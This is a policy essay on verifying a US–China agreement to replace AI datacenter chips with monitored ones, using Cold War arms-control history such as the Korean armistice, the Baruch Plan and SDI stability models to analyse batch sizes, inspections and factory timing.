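In June 1956 the UN Command suspended inspections in the South, and the remaining teams withdrew to the demilitarised zone. A year later, Major General Homer Litzenberg told the North Koreans that his side no longer felt bound by 13(d), as Time reported. The UN Command said it would resume its obligations once the North had restored the balance and shown that it would comply, which never happened. In January 1958 American forces in South Korea received nuclear-capable artillery and rockets.

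The North's violations were only part of the reason. By 1957 many American weapons from the war were obsolete and some were no longer in production, so piece-for-piece replacement was becoming impossible. If both sides had obeyed the rule, they would have had to equip their forces with outdated weapons. Washington also wanted to save money by relying on nuclear weapons rather than large garrisons.

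Taken literally, the same rule could not work for AI hardware, because monitored chips differ from legacy chips by design and buyers soon move on to newer models. An agreement could instead match total compute, so that 300 new chips could replace 900 old ones if each new chip was three times as fast. The two sides might still argue about "the same effectiveness", because H100-equivalents leave out memory and networking. But that dispute would be narrower than one over whether a jet fighter was equal to the propeller plane it replaced.

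Inspecting ports of entry, as in Korea, is a less promising model. Korea's armies imported most of their heavy weapons, so inspectors had some chance of catching them on the way in. The United States and China can both produce chips at home without moving anything across a border. A panel with equal numbers from each camp and no way to break a tie would also be poorly suited to judging disputed batches.

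The armistice survived the loss of 13(d), and neither side restarted the war, but the arms race that 13(d) was supposed to prevent went ahead. This suggests that an agreement can survive the failure of its replacement rule, at least where both sides have other reasons to keep the peace.

### Who gives up the bomb first

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it wanted an international system to prevent anyone else from making them, rather than rules for replacing existing weapons. A group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity agency, drew up a plan for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

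The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for bombs. National governments would keep only harmless uses, such as medical research. The report's consultants did not think inspectors alone could police national plants, because the same plants could serve peaceful and military purposes and governments would compete to build them.

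The authority could not have defended a plant against the army of the country where it stood. The report therefore recommended spreading plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. The seizure would be a clear warning and would give the seizing country no lasting advantage.

This idea can apply to AI datacenters, but the distribution of the jointly held compute would have to match what the two sides meant by balance. Suppose A and B, with their 100 and 40 units of compute, hand 60 and 24 units to a joint authority. A keeps 40 units and B keeps 16. If the authority puts half of its 84 units in each country and each country seizes the units on its territory, A ends up with 82 and B with 58, which raises B from 40% of A's compute to 71%. If the authority instead puts 60 units in A and 24 in B, the original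 ratio returns when both countries seize them. A would insist on that arrangement, but B might reasonably ask why an international authority should preserve A's lead.

A seized datacenter is also useful sooner than a seized uranium plant. In 1946, whoever seized a plant would still have needed time to make the material and build bombs from it. Chips can start a new task within minutes unless something in the hardware prevents it, so spreading out datacenters would give much less warning than spreading out uranium plants would have.

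During the transition, the authority would take over raw materials and begin its own research before it took over the American plants, and the United States would release its secrets gradually. The consultants acknowledged that if the plan broke down along the way, the United States would still have its plants and be in a favourable position. This reassured Congress but did not protect the Soviet Union if the Americans themselves caused the breakdown.

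Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Under the Baruch Plan, which he put to the UN in June 1946, states that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the agreement taking effect. They would work out controls separately, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

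Each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step first, which created a commitment problem. If the Soviet Union had opened its mines and laboratories, the United States could have found reasons to keep its bombs. The Soviet Union could have delayed inspections while its scientists finished their own bombs, even after the United States had destroyed its arsenal. The United States would also still have known how to make bombs, while the Soviet Union would have had to promise not to acquire that knowledge.

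At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the vote had no effect. In 1948 the Soviet Union offered an apparent compromise, under which the ban and the controls would come into force at the same time, but its proposed controls were much weaker than the ones the Americans wanted. The ban could also have taken effect in a day, years before an inspectorate could be built. By 1948 the American stockpile had grown from about nine bombs to about fifty. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

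In 1946 the two sides had almost nothing to exchange in matched steps, because only one of them had the atomic bomb. The United States and China both have AI chips, chip factories and trained models. Either country could pause after any batch if the other failed to complete its own, so neither would have to replace everything first. But their stocks are very unequal, and they could repeat the 1946 quarrel on a smaller scale over who opens its sites to inspectors before the first batch.

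### The transition to missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to find out whether the United States could shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Until then, each superpower had relied on its ability to retaliate after any attack. Reagan hoped both could eventually rely on defences instead. The change would take years, during which each side would have partial defences alongside its missiles.

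In a speech in February 1985, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, set out how the United States and the Soviet Union might move from nuclear weapons to non-nuclear defences in three phases. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech quotes the plan. For about ten years the two sides would make radical cuts in nuclear weapons. Then, during a transition period, they would rely increasingly on non-nuclear defences. Finally, they might eliminate nuclear weapons altogether. In *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), the White House promised to negotiate the "phased introduction of defensive systems into the force structures of both sides". It also said that the aim was balance, not superiority, but that the Soviet Union would have no veto.

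A paper attached to Reagan's *National Security Decision Directive 261* repeated three conditions for new defences. The defences had to be militarily effective, able to survive an attack, and "cost effective at the margin". The last condition meant that adding more defence had to be cheaper than adding the missiles needed to overcome it. If stopping one more warhead cost $10 million and building one more cost $5 million, the other side would build more. In a speech reported by Time, Nitze said of technologies that failed these tests, "We are not about to deploy them". Many experts doubted that any system in space could meet the conditions.

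The cost condition soon caused disagreement inside the administration. Officials reached "an uneasy compromise" by removing specific cost comparisons from the guidance, according to a memorandum the State Department later published. The memorandum also includes a complaint that the Pentagon, when asked to explain how the system would survive an attack, answered with half a page. Monitored chips could be held to a similar test of whether checking one more chip costs less than defeating the check. Governments that had already invested in a monitoring scheme would be tempted to loosen that test.

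#### How partial defences could tempt an attack

Several American groups studied whether such a transition would be safe. The best known work came from Glenn Kent, a retired general at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the military. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, which he wrote with DeValk and Thaler, defines first-strike stability as a situation in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. This stability depends on the difference between how a side fares if it attacks first and how it fares if it is attacked first, so two enormous arsenals can be stable if both would survive a first strike.

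Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, measured each side's defence by the number of warheads it could remove from an attack. A country had "assured survival" if its defence could stop everything the other side had. It had "conditional survival" if its defence could stop only the weakened retaliation after its own first strike. Conditional survival is dangerous because the country can save itself only by attacking first.

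Kent's memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008) gives a worked example in which the Soviet Union has 7,000 missile warheads. Of these, 5,000 are accurate enough to attack missile silos, and each has a 70% chance of destroying its target. The United States has 5,000 warheads, with 2,000 in 1,000 silos and 3,000 on submarines that the Soviet Union can't find. Each side's defence can stop 3,800 warheads.

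If the Soviet Union attacks first, it fires its 5,000 accurate warheads at the silos, and 1,200 get through. The United States keeps 800 of its 2,000 silo-based warheads. That figure fits an attack with five warheads aimed at each silo, in which the defence stops 76% of warheads at random and each one that gets through has a 70% chance of destroying its silo. A silo's chance of surviving is then (1 − 0.24 × 0.7)⁵, or about 40%. The United States retaliates with its 800 remaining silo-based warheads and 3,000 from submarines. The Soviet defence stops all 3,800, so the Soviet Union suffers no missile damage.

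If the United States attacks first, none of its 1,500 silo-killing warheads get through. The Soviet Union replies with 7,000 warheads, and 3,200 of them arrive. Only the Soviet Union has a reason to attack, although the defences are equal.

Repeating the calculation for other levels of defence shows where the danger lies. The middle columns give the number of American warheads that would hit the Soviet Union if it attacked first, and if the United States instead attacked first with everything it had:

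| Warheads each defence can stop | Hits if the Soviet Union attacks first | Hits if the United States attacks first | Damage avoided by attacking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,005 | 5,000 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 2,033 | 4,000 | 49% |
| 2,000 | 1,131 | 3,000 | 62% |
| 3,000 | 387 | 2,000 | 81% |
| 3,800 | 0 | 1,200 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | Nothing left to avoid |

With no defences, attacking first reduces the hits on the Soviet Union by two fifths but still leaves it in ruins. With defences at 3,800, attacking first reduces the hits from 1,200 to none. At 5,000, the incentive to attack first disappears because no American missile can get through, whether or not the Soviet Union attacks first. The incentive therefore grows throughout most of the transition and disappears only near the end.

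#### Measuring the incentive

Kent and Thaler later turned the incentive into a single index. A side's cost, C, is the share of its own assets it loses plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's assets that it fails to destroy. If both sides lose 70%, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79. The index multiplies two ratios, one for each country:

index = (C of attacking first ÷ C of attacking second) for the United States × the same ratio for the Soviet Union.

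An index of 1 means that neither side gains by attacking first. If whichever side attacks first loses 40% and the other loses 80%, the cost of attacking first is 0.46 and the cost of attacking second is 0.98. Each side's ratio is then 0.47, and the index is 0.22.

Kent and Thaler calculated the index for the forces of about 1989 with many combinations of American and Soviet defences. It was fairly high when neither side had defences and when both had very strong ones. It dropped in between, into what Kent calls a "sinkhole", where the American defence stopped roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet one 2,000 to 5,000. When Kent showed the chart to a senior SDI official, the official pointed near the bottom of the sinkhole and said that was where they wanted to be.

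The index was also high when only one side had strong defences, because the undefended side would suffer terribly whether it struck first or second. That situation is stable in the narrow sense, but no undefended government would call it balanced. A hardware replacement that gave A complete control over B's chips might be just as stable, but B would refuse it because it would also be unbalanced.

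#### Getting past the middle

Kent and DeValk thought a safe path existed, provided that the defences and the missiles could survive an attack. Given the forces of the 1980s, Kent writes, the United States would have had to build defences nearly twice as fast as the Soviet Union. For example, if the American defence could stop 5,000 warheads and the Soviet one 2,500, neither side could destroy a single silo. Whichever side struck first, the Soviet Union would suffer 2,500 hits and the United States 2,000. Equal defences were dangerous because American missiles were more vulnerable than Soviet ones and needed more protection.

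Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, thought that if each side built defences in competition with the other's missiles, a first strike would generally become more tempting. A small system might protect both countries against accidents and third countries without this effect, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed too large. They also thought any move towards defences would require both sides to have effective bombers, which could still retaliate when missiles could not.

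Supporters of SDI objected that even an imperfect defence would deter an attack, because Soviet leaders could not be sure which warheads would get through. The Heritage Foundation's *A Timetable for Deploying A Strategic Defense* called for a negotiated transition that would gradually reduce the missiles best suited to a first strike. *Interaction of strategic defenses with crisis stability* found that defences that attacked missiles both during launch and in mid-flight would increase stability. The effect on stability evidently depended on the type of defence and on each side's other forces.

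Dean Wilkening and Kenneth Watman ran a parallel study at RAND, and other analysts worked on the problem at the Livermore weapons laboratory. Chrzanowski (1991), writing from Livermore in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, thought the detailed results of this "cottage industry" mattered less than its main lesson, that forces must be able to survive a first strike. He called that lesson self-evident. He also warned that such models simulate a massive exchange very crudely and leave out most of what might cause a war.

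After meeting the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military commanders, for a plan to eliminate all ballistic missiles by 1996 without raising either the risk or the budget. Carlucci told him in *Elimination of Ballistic Missiles* that they could hold either the risk or the budget constant, but not both. The forces the Chiefs recommended would cost about $390 billion more than the budget allowed. Much of the extra money would fix weaknesses that had been unimportant while both sides had missiles. The Soviet Union had strong air defences and the United States had few, which would matter far more once both relied on bombers. The Chiefs suggested settling for a 50% cut first, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted defences in place before the last missiles were eliminated, in case the Soviet Union hid some.

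The cooperative transition never began. The Soviet Union argued that SDI would force it to build more missiles, and Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam admitted in a private note that the administration was struggling to reconcile defences with deep cuts. After the Cold War the two countries briefly considered a shared system, and a footnote in *Strategic Defenses* (2019) cites a joint statement on it from June 1992. They did not build it, so the sinkhole remains an untested prediction from models.

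#### A sinkhole for compute

AI hardware could have a dangerous middle too, if the new chips block forbidden work and one side can suddenly disable some of the other's legacy chips, for example with a cyberattack. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that both sides start with 100 legacy units and retire them at the same rate, and that a surprise attack can knock out 30:

| Legacy units on each side | Attacker's advantage if the attack disables 30 units | Attacker's advantage if it disables 30% |
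|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 to 70, or 1.4 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 60 | 60 to 30, or 2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 40 | 40 to 10, or 4 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 30 | 30 to none | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0 | No legacy compute left | No legacy compute left |

An attack that can disable a fixed number of legacy chips becomes more decisive as the legacy stock shrinks, even though the two sides remain equal at every step. If the attack can disable only a fixed share of the stock, the attacker's advantage does not grow. A state would move closer to that safer case by keeping its last legacy chips in several separately protected datacenters rather than at one convenient site. This applies Chrzanowski's lesson about survivable forces to chips.

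The comparison overstates the danger in one respect. Missiles arrive in about half an hour, but a state that has disabled its rival's legacy chips may need months to train a model that gives it a decisive edge. The victim could use that time to repair its datacenters, unlock its monitored chips if the design allowed it, or threaten retaliation by other means. The victim would have much less time if the attacker already had a trained model and needed compute only to run it.

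## Replacing datacenter chips in matched steps

How far the balance shifts during a replacement depends on what the two sides do first, how many chips they switch off at once and whether the faster side waits for the slower one. Three proposals published since April 2025 lay out a sequence of steps.

### What the proposals would do first

*AI 2040: Plan A* starts with new chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In his account, the American and Chinese governments would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they did. The governments would then locate existing chips using sales records and the huge power consumption of large datacenters. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5%. The governments would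 move the chips they found to licensed datacenters, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors could inspect. Equipment to monitor what the chips do there would take one or two years to prepare.

From the early 2030s, companies would train stronger models at these sites, up to a capability limit that both governments would raise at the same time and rate.

Controlling new chips first would soon cover most of the world's compute if the stock kept growing. At the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, legacy chips would fall to 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two, even if nobody moved any of them. But a legacy cluster that can train a dangerous model stays just as dangerous as its share of the total shrinks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) insist on tracking down existing chips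 as well, because they are concerned with the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, has drafted a treaty. It would require states to locate their existing chips, track new ones and monitor the use of both. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept at a monitored site. Inspectors' first task would be to tell whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuing physical access until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring for the chips themselves.

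Notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book on superintelligence, describe how the treaty could work in practice. Large datacenters would stay where they are and keep their private owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Finding the large sites might take only days or weeks. Moving chips into them could take longer, because some sites would first need more space.

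The notes also describe a staged version, in which states would declare and centralise all datacenters with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. According to the notes, staging would give states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret datacenters.

Stages based on the size of a site would also be lopsided. Even China's Horinger campus has fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the first deadline would apply to the biggest American sites and perhaps to no Chinese ones. The imbalance would matter little if one side only had to declare its sites a month earlier, but it would be serious if sites had to shut down to have their chips replaced. Each side could instead start with its largest sites and move to smaller ones until it had covered an agreed percentage of its compute.

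Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of existing chips, based on chip makers' records and any government registries. They hope that owners could then send back "some fraction" of the legacy chips to be retrofitted with flexHEGs. If flexHEG chips were scarce, states could reserve them for testing finished models in a way that other states could check, rather than for monitoring whole training runs. This would build some confidence with few devices, but it would not reveal a secret model trained on legacy chips. They also describe chips that run only approved models, which would suit the early batches of a replacement.

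Retrofitting existing chips could be faster than replacing them. *If Anyone Builds It* cites an estimate that it would take four years to get new chips that can be monitored securely, but suggests that retrofitting might take only one or two years if states were already tracking the old ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a way to verify datacenters without changing the AI chips. States would install specialised verification hardware in their datacenters and build a separate, mutually verified datacenter to run checks without exposing private data. The paper finds that this could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

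States could install some of that hardware almost at once. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that devices for recording traffic between a datacenter and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the datacenter's price. Two states could therefore install these devices at every declared site in a single step, before either had removed a chip. Recording the much heavier traffic inside the datacenter would probably have to begin gradually.

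All three proposals thus begin with work that leaves every chip running. Counting chips does not change the ratio of compute between the two sides, which starts to change when chips go offline. But the count gives each side a list of the other's datacenters that could also be used for targeting.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, A and B again start with 100 and 40 units of compute. Each new monitored chip does twice the work of the legacy chip it replaces, and each batch of legacy chips is off while crews replace it.

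| Situation, with batches of 25% | A | B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the replacement | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Only B replaces a batch, which is off | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Only B has replaced a batch | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Both are replacing a batch | 75 | 30 | 0.40 |
| A has finished and B's batch is still off | 125 | 30 | 0.24 |
| B has finished and A's batch is still off | 75 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Both have finished | 125 | 50 | 0.40 |

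If only B replaces its chips, B is weaker during the work and A is relatively weaker afterwards, so each side has a reason to object. If both start and finish together, the ratio of their compute stays the same. Both still temporarily lose a quarter of their compute, which could leave B exposed if it needed more than 30 units to defend its networks.

Finishing at different times does the most damage. If B finishes late, it falls to 0.24, which is worse than if only B had replaced its chips, because A now has new chips too. If the new chips were three times as fast as the old ones, B would fall to 0.20.

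The same delay would cut any starting ratio by the same proportion. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, put the American advantage at about fivefold. If that is right, a delay by B would reduce the ratio from 0.20 to 0.12 with 25% batches.

### What smaller batches cost

If s is the share of chips in the first batch, the lowest ratio when B is late is

0.40 × (1 − s) ÷ (1 + s).

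With 5% batches this is about 0.36. Later batches cause smaller falls because both sides already run some of the faster chips. Even the last of four 25% batches would take B only to 0.30.

Smaller batches need more inspections. Suppose that crews need three days to replace each 1% of a country's chips, and that inspectors then need 14 days to check the batch, whatever its size. If the batch stays off until they have finished, the costs are:

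| Batch size | Lowest ratio if B is late | Rounds of inspection on each side | Days each batch is off | Days in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.24 | 4 | 89 | 356 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 10 | 44 | 440 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 20 | 29 | 580 |
| 1% | 0.39 | 100 | 17 | 1,700 |

Replacing chips in batches of 5% instead of 25% removes three quarters of the fall and adds about seven months. Cutting the batches further to 1% reduces the fall only slightly more and adds three years. Long replacements are also a problem because the world's compute would increase almost sevenfold in 580 days at the recent rate of growth.

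The companies that own the chips might prefer smaller batches, because each chip would be out of use for 29 days instead of 89. But the inspectors would have to complete five times as many rounds.

Overlapping the work would save much of the time. Crews could replace the second batch while inspectors checked the first, as long as neither side began a third batch until both had finished the first. With 5% batches, the whole replacement would take 314 days. Up to 10% of each side's chips would be off at once, so the lowest ratio would be 0.33, the same as with separate 10% batches. The work would finish four months sooner than it would with those larger batches.

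The bargaining model used earlier for a temporary dip gives a rough idea of how large a batch can be. Suppose each side's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of their combined compute. B's chance then starts at 29% and falls to 27% if a 5% batch is late, or to 19% if a 25% batch is late. With the same costs and discount factor as before, A would do better to wait than to exploit the dip if batches were smaller than about 8%, even if B dictated terms after recovering. The model assumes the dip lasts a year, so 8% should not be treated as a safe limit for steps of a few weeks. The model does suggest that 25% batches would be risky and 5% batches much less so.

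A 5% batch could be one or two large sites. If the United States has three quarters of the world's roughly 17 million H100-equivalents, 5% of its stock is about 640,000, or half the number at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. 5% of that is about 100,000, slightly more than Horinger has.

### Equal percentages or equal amounts

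The example assumes that both sides replace the same percentage of their chips. If they replaced equal amounts instead, say 10 units each per step, B would finish after four steps and A would still have 60 legacy units:

| Steps finished | All chips, B ÷ A | Legacy chips, B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0 |

Both sides would have reason to object. A's lead in total compute would shrink until A replaced the rest of its chips. If the new chips blocked forbidden work, B would have no breakout capability left by the fourth step, while A would still have 60 units. If both sides instead replace equal percentages of their chips, both ratios stay at 0.40 after every step until no legacy chips are left.

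The actual gap in compute makes it even less practical for both countries to replace equal amounts. King projected that China would own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. If so, a batch containing 5% of American compute would exceed China's entire stock.

Replacing equal percentages requires a reliable starting count. Epoch AI's estimate for China includes about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If a third of B's 40 units were smuggled and B declared only the other 27, a 25% step would take 6.7 units offline instead of 10, and 13 units would remain outside the agreement after B had replaced everything it declared. Owners who declared smuggled chips would also be admitting that they had received them, so an honest count might require an American promise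 not to punish them.

The two sides' new chips might also differ in speed. If A's were three times as fast as its old ones and B's only twice as fast, replacing equal percentages would leave A with 300 units and B with 80, a ratio of 0.27. To keep the ratio at 0.40, A would have to stop at 200 units and leave a third of its new chips uninstalled. The agreement would therefore have to require both sides to remove equal percentages of their legacy chips and to increase the total compute they run at the same rate. American chip companies would dislike the second requirement, because the slower supplier's progress would limit their sales.

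### When to remove the old chips and start the new ones

Under the Washington Naval Treaty, a navy kept its old battleship until the new one was ready. Datacenter operators could do the same if they had spare space and electricity. The two sides could also agree not to start any new chips until both had finished a batch. The table shows what each side could run if A had finished a 25% batch and B had not:

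| Old chips | New chips | A | B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed before the new ones arrive | Each side starts its own when ready | 125 | 30 | 0.24 |
| Kept until the new ones run | Each side starts its own when ready | 125 | 40 | 0.32 |
| Removed before the new ones arrive | Both sides start together | 75 | 30 | 0.40 |
| Kept until the new ones run | Both sides start together | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |

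The last combination is the safest because neither side loses compute while it waits for the other. But each side must switch off its old chips the moment its new ones start. If A kept both sets running while B was late, A would have 150 units to B's 40, and the ratio would drop to 0.27.

An operator could keep the old chips running until their replacements are installed. It would put the first batch of new chips in an empty hall, switch the work over, then clear out the old hall for the next batch. With 5% batches, the country would need only about 5% more space and power. An empty hall would cost little compared with leaving chips idle, but both sides would have to prepare the halls and power connections before the first step.

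Starting together lets the slower side delay the faster one. In the safest arrangement, every day of delay denies A 25 units of extra compute and B only 10. B might accept its own loss to impose the larger one on A, especially if it thought A would use the new chips better. One remedy is to let each side start the same proportion of its batch. If B had only 60% of its new chips ready, A could start 60% of its own, and the ratio would stay at 0.40.

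The two sides would also need a quick way to settle disagreements over whether a batch was ready. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critique of Plan A, quotes a scene from the plan in which American and Chinese regulators disagree over a new training method in 2031. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they "bargain and threaten" until Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries. The critique contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results than raw power would.

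Leaders might settle one dispute about training methods by phone, but replacing chips in twenty steps would create many disputes about loose cables, missing serial numbers and failed chips. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Unresolved complaints go to an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The deadlines would be useful for replacing chips in batches, but the council could deadlock, so the agreement would need a default rule that applies while a dispute lasts. Keeping the disputed chips off and letting both sides start equal proportions of the rest would probably be the rule that either side would be least tempted to abuse.

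### Reserves against delay

A state could also keep a reserve of chips to use when its new batch is late. If both sides remove their old chips first and each starts its new ones when ready, a delay to B's batch would leave it with 30 units against A's 125 with 25% batches. B would need another 20 units to restore the ratio of 0.40. That reserve would be half of B's original stock, which would defeat the purpose of replacing the chips. With 5% batches, B would need only four extra units, or 10% of its original stock.

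If the reserve consists of legacy chips, it adds to breakout capability, so both sides would want it sealed and fitted with an alarm that alerts them if anyone opens it. A reserve of monitored chips would be safer, but a state that is behind schedule because it has too few monitored chips has none to spare.

The faster side could instead lend compute to the slower one. To restore the ratio, A would have to lend B about 2.9 units with 5% batches and about 14 with 25% batches, because each unit lent would lower A's total as well as raise B's. Chinese companies already rent American chips, so they could use borrowed compute for ordinary business. But China's armed forces would not run war plans in an American datacenter, and A could cut off the loan in a crisis, when B would need it most.

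Adding spare time to the schedule would be simpler than lending chips or opening a reserve. Ten extra days in each of twenty steps would absorb short delays, but would add 200 days to the replacement if the steps did not overlap.

### Which work should move first

A batch that contains 5% of a country's compute may do much more or less than 5% of its important work. Suppose each side uses 40% of its chips to train models, so A has 40 units for training and B has 16. If A takes its first 25% batch entirely from chips that serve customers and B takes its batch entirely from training clusters, B has 6 training units left while A still has 40. B's training compute has dropped from 40% of A's to 15%, although both sides have replaced the agreed percentage of their chips.

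The percentages could instead apply separately to training clusters, chips that serve customers, and military sites, just as the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set percentages for each type of weapon. The rule should classify chips by how they are connected rather than by their current use, because an operator can switch a well-connected cluster from serving customers to training a model within minutes.

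A small trial on ordinary commercial chips would be a better start than Kokotajlo and colleagues' proposal to replace the most important chips first, because crews and inspectors have the least experience at the beginning. Work for customers is also easier to interrupt, since an operator can send requests to another datacenter while one hall is off. Monitored chips that run only approved models could take over this work early, without anyone having to decide which new training to permit.

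Training clusters are harder to divide into batches. Chips on a training run work together closely, so removing some may slow or stop the rest. Operators would disrupt training least by replacing a whole cluster between runs, but the cluster might be far larger than a 5% batch. The two governments could make an exception for such clusters if both replaced one at the same time, kept the old chips until the new ones worked, and started the new clusters together.

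Military sites might resist inspection until the end, which would leave each side's last legacy chips with its armed forces. Aarne and Petrie suggest that flexHEGs could operate in datacenters with no connection to outside networks. Only short statements that the site was following the rules would leave the building. Military chips might then be replaced in the early batches, but each army would first have to trust that the statements contained nothing else.

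### Letting the other side or a lottery choose

Under these rules, the two governments must still agree on which clusters matter most. Two Cold War ideas could reduce the need for that agreement.

In the 1980s, Stephen Salter, an engineer at the University of Edinburgh, proposed a way for the superpowers to disarm without agreeing on what any weapon was worth. Each side would assign every part of its own arsenal a percentage of the arsenal's total value. The other side would then choose which parts to scrap, up to an agreed percentage. The method resembles sharing a cake by having one child cut and the other choose.

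Letting each side choose what the other gives up, based on the other's declared values, gives both a reason to value their weapons honestly. Suppose A has a training cluster that it believes is worth 20% of its total capability, but declares it as 10% to make it look unimportant. In a step of 10%, B can take the whole cluster, and A loses twice the agreed amount. If A declares the cluster as 40%, A has to undervalue something else, because the total can't exceed 100%. With honest values, A never loses more than the agreed percentage by its own estimate.

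Both sides can also feel safer after an exchange. A may think two of its clusters each provide 10% of its capability, while B sees one as 30% of the threat from A and the other as 2%. If B chooses the one it sees as the larger threat, A loses 10% of its capability and B removes 30% of the threat it sees. A can do the same with B's clusters.

In a hardware replacement, the choice would determine which chips each side replaces next. This method would work less well than with missiles, because a chip's value depends on the work it is doing. If B chose A's main training cluster, A could move the work to another well-connected site before the crews arrived. Clusters also depend on each other. B might choose a small site that stored the data for ten larger ones, and A would lose far more than the value it had declared for that site. To prevent this, each item on the list would have to be able to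 work independently.

Salter's method would also let a government damage particular foreign companies. China could choose only Google's datacenters at every step until Google lost customers to competitors, and the United States could do the same to Huawei. A limit on how much of one company's compute could be off at once would reduce this risk. The values would also be sensitive, because a rival could use them to choose which sites to attack. The method would not settle whether A should keep its lead, since it only helps two states make equal percentage cuts by their own valuations.

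Around 1960, Louis Sohn, an international lawyer at Harvard, proposed a way to phase in inspections as states disarmed. The United States would not disarm without inspections, and the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would find its military sites before the Americans had given up their weapons. Under Sohn's proposal, each state would divide its territory into zones and declare what each zone contained. A random draw would open one zone to inspectors, and further draws would open more as disarmament went on. Because no state could know which zone would come next, each would have a reason to declare all its zones honestly. The American disarmament outline of 1962 included a version of this idea.

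For datacenters, the main advantage is that neither side would have to reveal all its sites at the start. Each could declare the total compute in a zone and give exact locations only after the draw. This would limit how many targets a rival could learn about before it had opened a similar share of its own territory.

This scheme is weak because AI work can finish before inspectors arrive. Suppose each state has ten zones, draws one at random for inspection at each step, and hides a forbidden training cluster in one of them. After three steps, inspectors have only a 30% chance of having reached the right zone. A hidden missile would still be there when inspectors reached its zone, but a state could finish training its model, copy it to another zone and leave only idle chips behind. Zones on a map would also miss chips that companies rent abroad. Equal zones would be hard to draw because compute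 is so concentrated. By the rough figures above, Colossus 2 alone has about 9% of American compute.

A lottery might be more useful for choosing what to replace than for choosing where to inspect. After a complete count, each state could divide its declared chips into twenty lots it considered equally valuable, and a public draw would choose the next lot to replace on each side. Neither state could save its best clusters until last or single out a foreign company. But if each had one vital lot among the twenty, the chance that both were drawn in the same step would be one in twenty. Separate draws for training clusters and other sites would match the replaced lots more closely, but the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as a training cluster.

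## Timing the change in chip factories

Two states can replace their chips only as fast as factories make new ones, which makes factories harder to keep balanced than datacenters. If a crew falls behind at one datacenter, the other state can wait a few weeks, but a state with slower factories will be late at every step and can't build faster ones before the replacement is over. Factories also keep their value if the deal ends, because they can go on making chips, while a datacenter has only the chips already installed.

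### How long a factory takes

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced in 2020 that it would build factories in the United States. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, that the company's first Arizona plant was increasing production after five years of construction. The second plant was due to receive its equipment in the last quarter of 2026, and the third in September 2027.

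TSMC hopes to make 3-nanometre chips in volume at the second plant in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Even a finished building therefore needs six to fifteen months from the arrival of its machines to volume production. TSMC broke ground on the fifth plant on December 4, 2026, and has not said publicly when it will produce its first chips. The wait is not due to a lack of money, since the company has committed a total of $265 billion to its American operations, according to James's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026).

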